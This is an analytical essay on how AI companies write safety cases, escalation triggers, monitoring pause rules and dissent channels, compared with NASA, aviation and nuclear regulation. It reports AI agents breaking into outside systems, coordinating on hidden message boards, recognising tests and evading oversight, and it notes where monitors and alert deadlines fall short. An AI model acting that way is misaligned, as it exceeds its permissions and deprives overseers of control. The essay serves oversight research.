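| The report considers nine separate pathways to harm | Vanishes |

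The sentence keeps the most obvious caveat, that the risk is not zero, but it omits the future models, and that omission could matter more to a decision. A reader of the conclusion would think it concerned models that Anthropic had already released, whereas an executive could use the full argument to support releasing a new one. That executive would need to know the limits of the specified scope and who had checked that the new model was within them.

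An outside reader who found the report "long and dry" wrote *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which restores the nine pathways. Their number matters because if each had a 1% chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one did could be as high as 9%. An executive should ask whether "very low" describes the risk from each pathway or from all nine together.

Anthropic published a 53-page successor on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An executive reading at two minutes a page would need an hour and three-quarters to finish it. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) led with a finding that the model had knowingly supported chemical weapon development, next to the company's rating of catastrophic risk as very low. Neither the headline nor the opening sentence mentions that, according to Anthropic,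 the model gave this support "in small ways". The two findings are compatible because the rating concerns sabotage by the model, while helping a person make a weapon is misuse. Readers can infer little from a low rating on one top claim about dangers outside that claim.

### What the outside reviews added

METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic showed it an unredacted text, so METR could check arguments that the public could not. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR judged that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. It had reached the same judgement on the February version. METR (2026) expected the content of the public report to change to match the March text, and promised another review if further changes affected its opinions.

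A review applies to one version of a safety case, so an executive who hears that "METR reviewed the report" should know whether the text changed afterwards. METR published an appendix on the differences between its two reviews, so readers can see which of its opinions changed. This is a good practice that internal reports could copy.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) later assessed another Anthropic argument, that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. The review found no problems with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but recommended changes to its surveys of how staff use its models, including a larger sample and more finely graded answers. It added that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which could contribute to the same risk.

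A safety case can therefore report its evidence faithfully even when the evidence is thin. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all say no. By the formula used for the 200 trials, the share of all researchers who would say yes could be as high as 14%. The yes-or-no answers also wouldn't show whether the model could do half of a junior colleague's work. An accurate summary of the survey would pass a check on presentation, but the executive would still know little about how much the model speeds up research.

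The reports also go out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the company's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models about a week after that date, although the earliest had happened in April. A safety case needs to state its cut-off date clearly, and someone has to reopen it when a new fact affects one of its claims. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

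METR has also written its own risk assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for the report than earlier outside evaluators had received. An assessor who writes the argument can choose the top claim and add branches that a company left out. But the assessor still depends on the companies for evidence, so a missing transcript could mislead them as easily as it could mislead a reviewer.

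### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply to an earlier decision, whether to start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. This admission is useful because readers might otherwise assume that a document called a safety case meets the standard of those industries.

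According to 卜's Chinese news summary of the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the case should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Teams should track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, a check that the third sub-claim in the coding-model case lacked. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' interactions so that an investigator can go back to the original evidence.

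The guidelines also include steps to counter confirmation bias. Another team member writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, each with a veto, then review the case. If a serious new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case (a "defeater" in the language of safety cases), the company should reopen its decision and start a plan to pause the affected runs.

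The dissent report could preserve a doubt that a launch file would omit, but that depends largely on who writes it. A colleague who shares the training team's deadline and beliefs may raise only the doubts the team can answer. The team's answer could also be wrong, just as a Boeing engineer was wrong to write that faulty data would shut MCAS down. It would be safer for the dissenter, not the training team, to decide whether an answer had resolved a doubt. Leaders could then see the unresolved doubts on the first page.

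凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that the leaders in charge of a run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives leaders a reason to want a sound case, but also a mild dissent report if a reviewer's dissent delays the run and counts against them.

The same article mentions a requirement to trace the downstream uses of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring other models' work. If the grader in the coding-model trials turned out to be misaligned, every safety case that relied on its grades would need to be reopened, and the company could identify those cases only if it had recorded where it used the grader.

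By November, OpenAI had gone beyond making recommendations and introduced safety cases. It had also fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, according to Korbak and colleagues. They urged the company to keep its commitment to embed outside auditors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. He welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. An assessor without such access may see a safety case and its dissent report, but not the messages in which the team decided which doubts to write down.

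## Escalation rules, dissent channels and direct access to the board

When OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, they could decide whether to tell anyone more senior. An escalation trigger removes that choice by fixing in advance which observations staff must report, to whom and how fast. A dissent channel is for someone who has raised a concern and thinks the answer was wrong. AI companies now have both, though most are new or unfinished, while aviation, spaceflight and nuclear regulation have used similar ones for decades.

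### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership on launches. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company, though the 2025 framework does not name them. Leadership can reject the group's recommendations, subject to oversight by the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board.

The committee can overrule leadership only on matters it knows about. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman to ask when the committee had learned of the summer's break-ins and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. OpenAI's technical report on the incident answers neither question. Zico Kolter testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay, which shows that it uses its influence but not how much it is never told about.

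It would help if the advisory group had to send its original text to the committee whenever leadership rejected a recommendation. Rejections are presumably rare, so this would add little to the directors' reading.

Under another useful rule in OpenAI's governance framework, the company records why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. In the coding-model case, one such condition might be "if the model can recognise our tests". Anyone with access to the document who later found evidence of recognition would know that the approval needed another look.

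Rules like these also depend on stable teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a company moves the people who write the reports, someone has to check that each reporting duty still has an owner.

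### Half an hour to rule out a problem

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to write escalation triggers for misaligned behaviour. They are meant to cover attempts to get around a boundary or past another organisation's security, and unauthorised coordination between agents. Each severity level will have its own response. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. Much of the plan was still in development when OpenAI described it in August.

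The monitoring rule was further along. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that run on every token a model produces and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

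This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what happened to Thiokol's engineers on the evening before Challenger's launch. It also causes many unnecessary pauses. Suppose staff receive 100 such alerts a month and three are real. In half an hour, they can clear 70 of the 97 false alerts and confirm one of the real ones. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause the other 30 activities, including all three real problems. If they had to confirm a problem before pausing, they would pause one activity and leave two real problems running. OpenAI's rule therefore stops two more real problems but adds 27 needless pauses. With these invented figures, the rule is worthwhile if letting a real problem run does more than about 14 times as much harm as a needless pause.

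Researchers help decide whether an alert that would stop their own experiment is conclusively false. After several needless pauses, they may start to accept weaker proof that an alert is false. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the team review a sample of the alerts they cleared.

An hour may also be too long once an attack is under way. According to OpenAI's timeline, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data to an agent at 04:38 on 11 July, and live credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04. Those 26 minutes are shorter than the target for the first alert alone. The rule works best against early signs, so OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach is important. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

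The monitoring requirement applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra models, which may be able to hack at OpenAI's "Critical" level, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covers, which gives teams a reason to argue that their work is exempt. But unlike many older rules, the requirement depends on what a model can do, not on whether the company plans to release it.

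### Telling someone who isn't your manager

An automatic monitor can't detect that a manager has cut a doubt from a launch file, so the company needs a person to object. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns through ordinary channels first. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous line. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. It may instead conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter.

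The stated purpose of this review is to find out whether the right people are deciding "based on sufficient information". That is close to asking whether the report they received is adequate. The review suits structural loss well because nobody has to accuse anyone. An evaluator could write, "The launch file leaves out 30 trials in which the model may have recognised a test", and Compliance could ask the executive whether they knew about them.

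But the policy sets deadlines only for reports of misconduct, which OpenAI aims to acknowledge within two business days and normally follows with an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance promises to say when its review has ended but sets no deadline for finishing it. An evaluator with a launch two weeks away might therefore get a faster response by alleging that a colleague intentionally broke a safety policy, which counts as misconduct, than by reporting an unintentional omission. If most omissions are unintentional, this is a bad incentive.

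AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company. OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations on an earlier version. However, the policy gives people who disagree with the outcome of a report no appeal and no direct route to the board committee. It also contains no plans to publish how many people use the channel or what happens to their reports. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the channel solves problems or whether people trust it.

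AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If 95% of whistleblowers go to their company first, they would account for 95% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

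Anonymity gives limited protection in a small team. If only five evaluators know about the 30 suspect trials, one of them must have written any anonymous message about those trials. If one of the five argued about the trials at last week's meeting, their manager will probably guess who wrote it.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a process for publishing cases of misalignment, which lets any employee flag a case for review. OpenAI promises to publish ready cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases take longer, and legal or security duties can delay any case. An employee who wants to publish a case but is overruled can go to senior leaders, though they may be the ones who objected.

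These deadlines cannot help until someone notices a problem. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the first six reports concern behaviour that the company observed over the preceding six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI noticed that incident months after it happened.

Staff sometimes reach directors informally. According to Korbak and colleagues, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees OpenAI fired, had worked on commitments between companies and discussed them with board members and top executives. The three also mention rumours of an allegation about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised the allegation with them. Whether or not the rumours are true, an employee who hears them may hesitate to write to a director unless a rule clearly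 permits it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model can go ahead. If they approve it, they send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the underlying capability report and the feedback from staff. This is a good safeguard against structural loss because directors can read a doubt in its author's own words, though they still need time to do so.

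The same version allowed staff to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to one or more directors if the report concerned that officer. The officer also had to update the board on substantial breaches and overall trends. According to AIWI, Anthropic had published a policy on reporting such breaches by January 2026. But a decision can be bad without breaching a policy. According to Boeing, its failure to tell the regulator about the ten-second test broke no rule, so a channel for reporting breaches might have turned away an engineer who raised it.

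Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the response when a model reaches an early-warning threshold. The framework describes no way for a dissenting employee to reach the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AIWI noted that, as of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. The companies may have good internal procedures, but outsiders can't assess them.

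### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations of the act. The developer must send whoever made the report monthly updates, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the developer must not share it with that person. In its January assessment, AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly include the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, although OpenAI may do all three in practice.

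The quarterly duty is the closest thing in these rules to guaranteed access to the board, but a summary can satisfy it, and quarterly reporting is slow. Suppose an employee had reported the agents' unauthorised internet access on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in to Hugging Face began. If directors received reports every 91 days, and the next one was equally likely to arrive on any day in that period, they would have had only about an even chance of hearing before the break-in.

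SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve physical harm or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could probably qualify only under that category, and lawyers could argue about nearly every part of the category's definition.

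In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send regulators a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its reports. Under the code, once a company becomes aware of a serious incident, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. These reports go to authorities rather than the public.

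Some worrying behaviour fits none of the EU categories well. According to Blumenthal, researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The Next Web argued that an unused wiki full of agents' messages was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. But an executive deciding whether to resume a training run would surely want to know about it.

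Models that a company uses only internally are harder still to cover. SB 53 requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. The more detailed public report is due only when a developer releases a model. The EU's duties apply mainly to models on the European market. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both sets of rules. The framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

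### Formal dissent at NASA

After the Columbia accident, NASA set up technical authorities, senior specialists in engineering, safety and health whose funding does not come from the programmes they oversee. A programme manager therefore can't cut a specialist's budget for objecting. NASA also wrote a procedure for formal dissent, in which the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing, up to the NASA administrator.

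The joint document is the most useful part of the procedure for preserving uncertainty. On the morning of Challenger's launch, Marshall's director learned that Thiokol had settled its concern about the cold, but not that its managers had done so by overruling their engineers. Under the later procedure, Roger Boisjoly could have insisted that the next level receive a page describing the cold, the earlier damage and the managers' reasons for disagreeing. But he would have had to sign it and wait for an answer the night before the launch.

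NASA made a well-known decision under the new arrangements in 2024. In June, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing thought the capsule could safely bring them home. NASA officials publicly acknowledged that their own specialists disagreed, and in August they decided to return Starliner empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

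The safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious, because a safe landing was likely even if the risk was far above NASA's limit. That limit, for the chance of losing a crew on such a mission, was 1 in 270. A capsule would land safely 99.6% of the time at that rate, and 95% of the time at a rate of 1 in 20.

It is also hard to credit the written procedure in particular, because NASA's leaders remembered Columbia, had another spacecraft available and were under close public scrutiny. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation that classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. It found that arguments about how to bring the crew home had led to unprofessional conduct. Thrusters had also failed on earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA had put a crew aboard without fully establishing why. Dissent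 seems to have influenced the return, but NASA's arrangements did not prevent the launch.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

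The FAA soon set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA removes names before it shares anything, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

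That is strong evidence that people will report when their reports go to an outsider and they get some protection. It is weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes, because while flying became much safer over the same decades, airlines also got better aircraft, training and collision warnings. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports on a hazard doesn't show how common it is.

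An AI company would find some of this hard to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, so a report without a name reveals little about who wrote it. Pilots also mostly report events they were involved in, while an evaluator may be reporting their boss's decision. But an AI company could still have someone outside it receive reports. OpenAI took on four assessors in November, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. Staff might tell an assessor something they wouldn't tell Compliance, although OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed their terms.

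### Differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets an employee file a differing professional opinion against an established agency position. A panel, usually of three people, including one chosen from a list the employee suggests, studies the opinion and writes a report. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Because each opinion has a numbered file and goes through this process, someone has to answer it in writing, whereas a busy executive can ignore an email about monitoring.

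Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that the plant had not shown it could meet its licence conditions after a new earthquake fault was discovered nearby. The NRC disagreed and rejected his appeal in September 2014, a few weeks after his confidential filing had reached the press. No earthquake has tested who was right, so the case shows only that the process produced a reasoned answer after more than a year.

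Employees usually file only a handful of these opinions a year, too few to show whether they improve the NRC's decisions. Staff may settle most disputes informally, or they may fear the consequences of filing. In an internal NRC study in 2018, people who had formally disagreed reported reprisals, so fear is at least part of the reason.

### Matching the design to the failure

No arrangement addresses every way a warning can fail. The older ones have a longer record, but not necessarily better evidence that they work.

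| Design | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost or gap | What outcomes show so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's triggers and pause rule | Structural loss | False alarms, and behaviour nobody listed | OpenAI's reconstruction of one incident |
| OpenAI's anonymous line | Silence | Compliance can filter it; small teams offer little cover | No published usage figures |
| Quarterly reports to directors under SB 53 | Silence and concealment | Directors may hear too late | Too new to judge |
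| OpenAI's publication deadlines | Concealment | Security details may leak; the company selects the cases | Six reports on the first day |
| NASA's formal dissent | Disregard | Someone has to sign, and there must be time | A cautious decision on Starliner, after a launch that NASA later criticised |
| Aviation's confidential reports | Silence | Reports don't show how common a hazard is | Over two million reports; effect on crashes unclear |
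| NRC's differing opinions | Disregard | Cases take months, and staff fear reprisals | A handful of cases a year, few with a testable answer |

By this standard, AI companies have adopted their designs without yet testing them. Only the confidential aviation system has clearly solved the problem it was built for, getting people to talk. It relied on protection granted by a regulator and on a recipient outside the pilots' companies. An AI company cannot fully provide either by itself.

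Direct access need not overwhelm the board, though companies may worry that it would. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff and 2% of them write to the board's safety committee each year. A committee that met monthly would receive about eight messages before each meeting and could spend 15 minutes on each in two hours. There could be hundreds of automated alerts a week, however, and most should go to engineers. Downs's case for letting people bypass the middle levels therefore seems much stronger for human objections than for automated alerts.

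Leaks are a more serious risk. Anyone who reads a message to directors about a security flaw learns where the flaw is. OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct, but also tells staff that they may report to outside authorities without notifying the company or facing retaliation. Employees who have no internal channel they trust have more reason to go outside the company, so a good internal channel may prevent some leaks.

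Lists of triggers will always miss some behaviour, because the people who write them can't foresee everything. Before May 2026, a rule about agents leaving notes for each other in a software store would have seemed odd. A broad trigger, such as "report anything an agent did that surprised you and that it had no permission to do", would have covered the message board, but it would also produce many trivial reports. A company could send those reports to one person whose job is to look for patterns across teams. Such a person might have connected what three groups of OpenAI staff saw between May and July.

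Companies could test their escalation rules before another accident by planting realistic findings in test results and timing how long each takes to reach someone with the power to pause the work. If 20 planted findings all arrived in time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14%, which is a loose bound but better than having no estimate. Staff must not be able to tell the planted findings from real ones, or the company will have the same problem with its employees that the evaluators had with the 30 trials.
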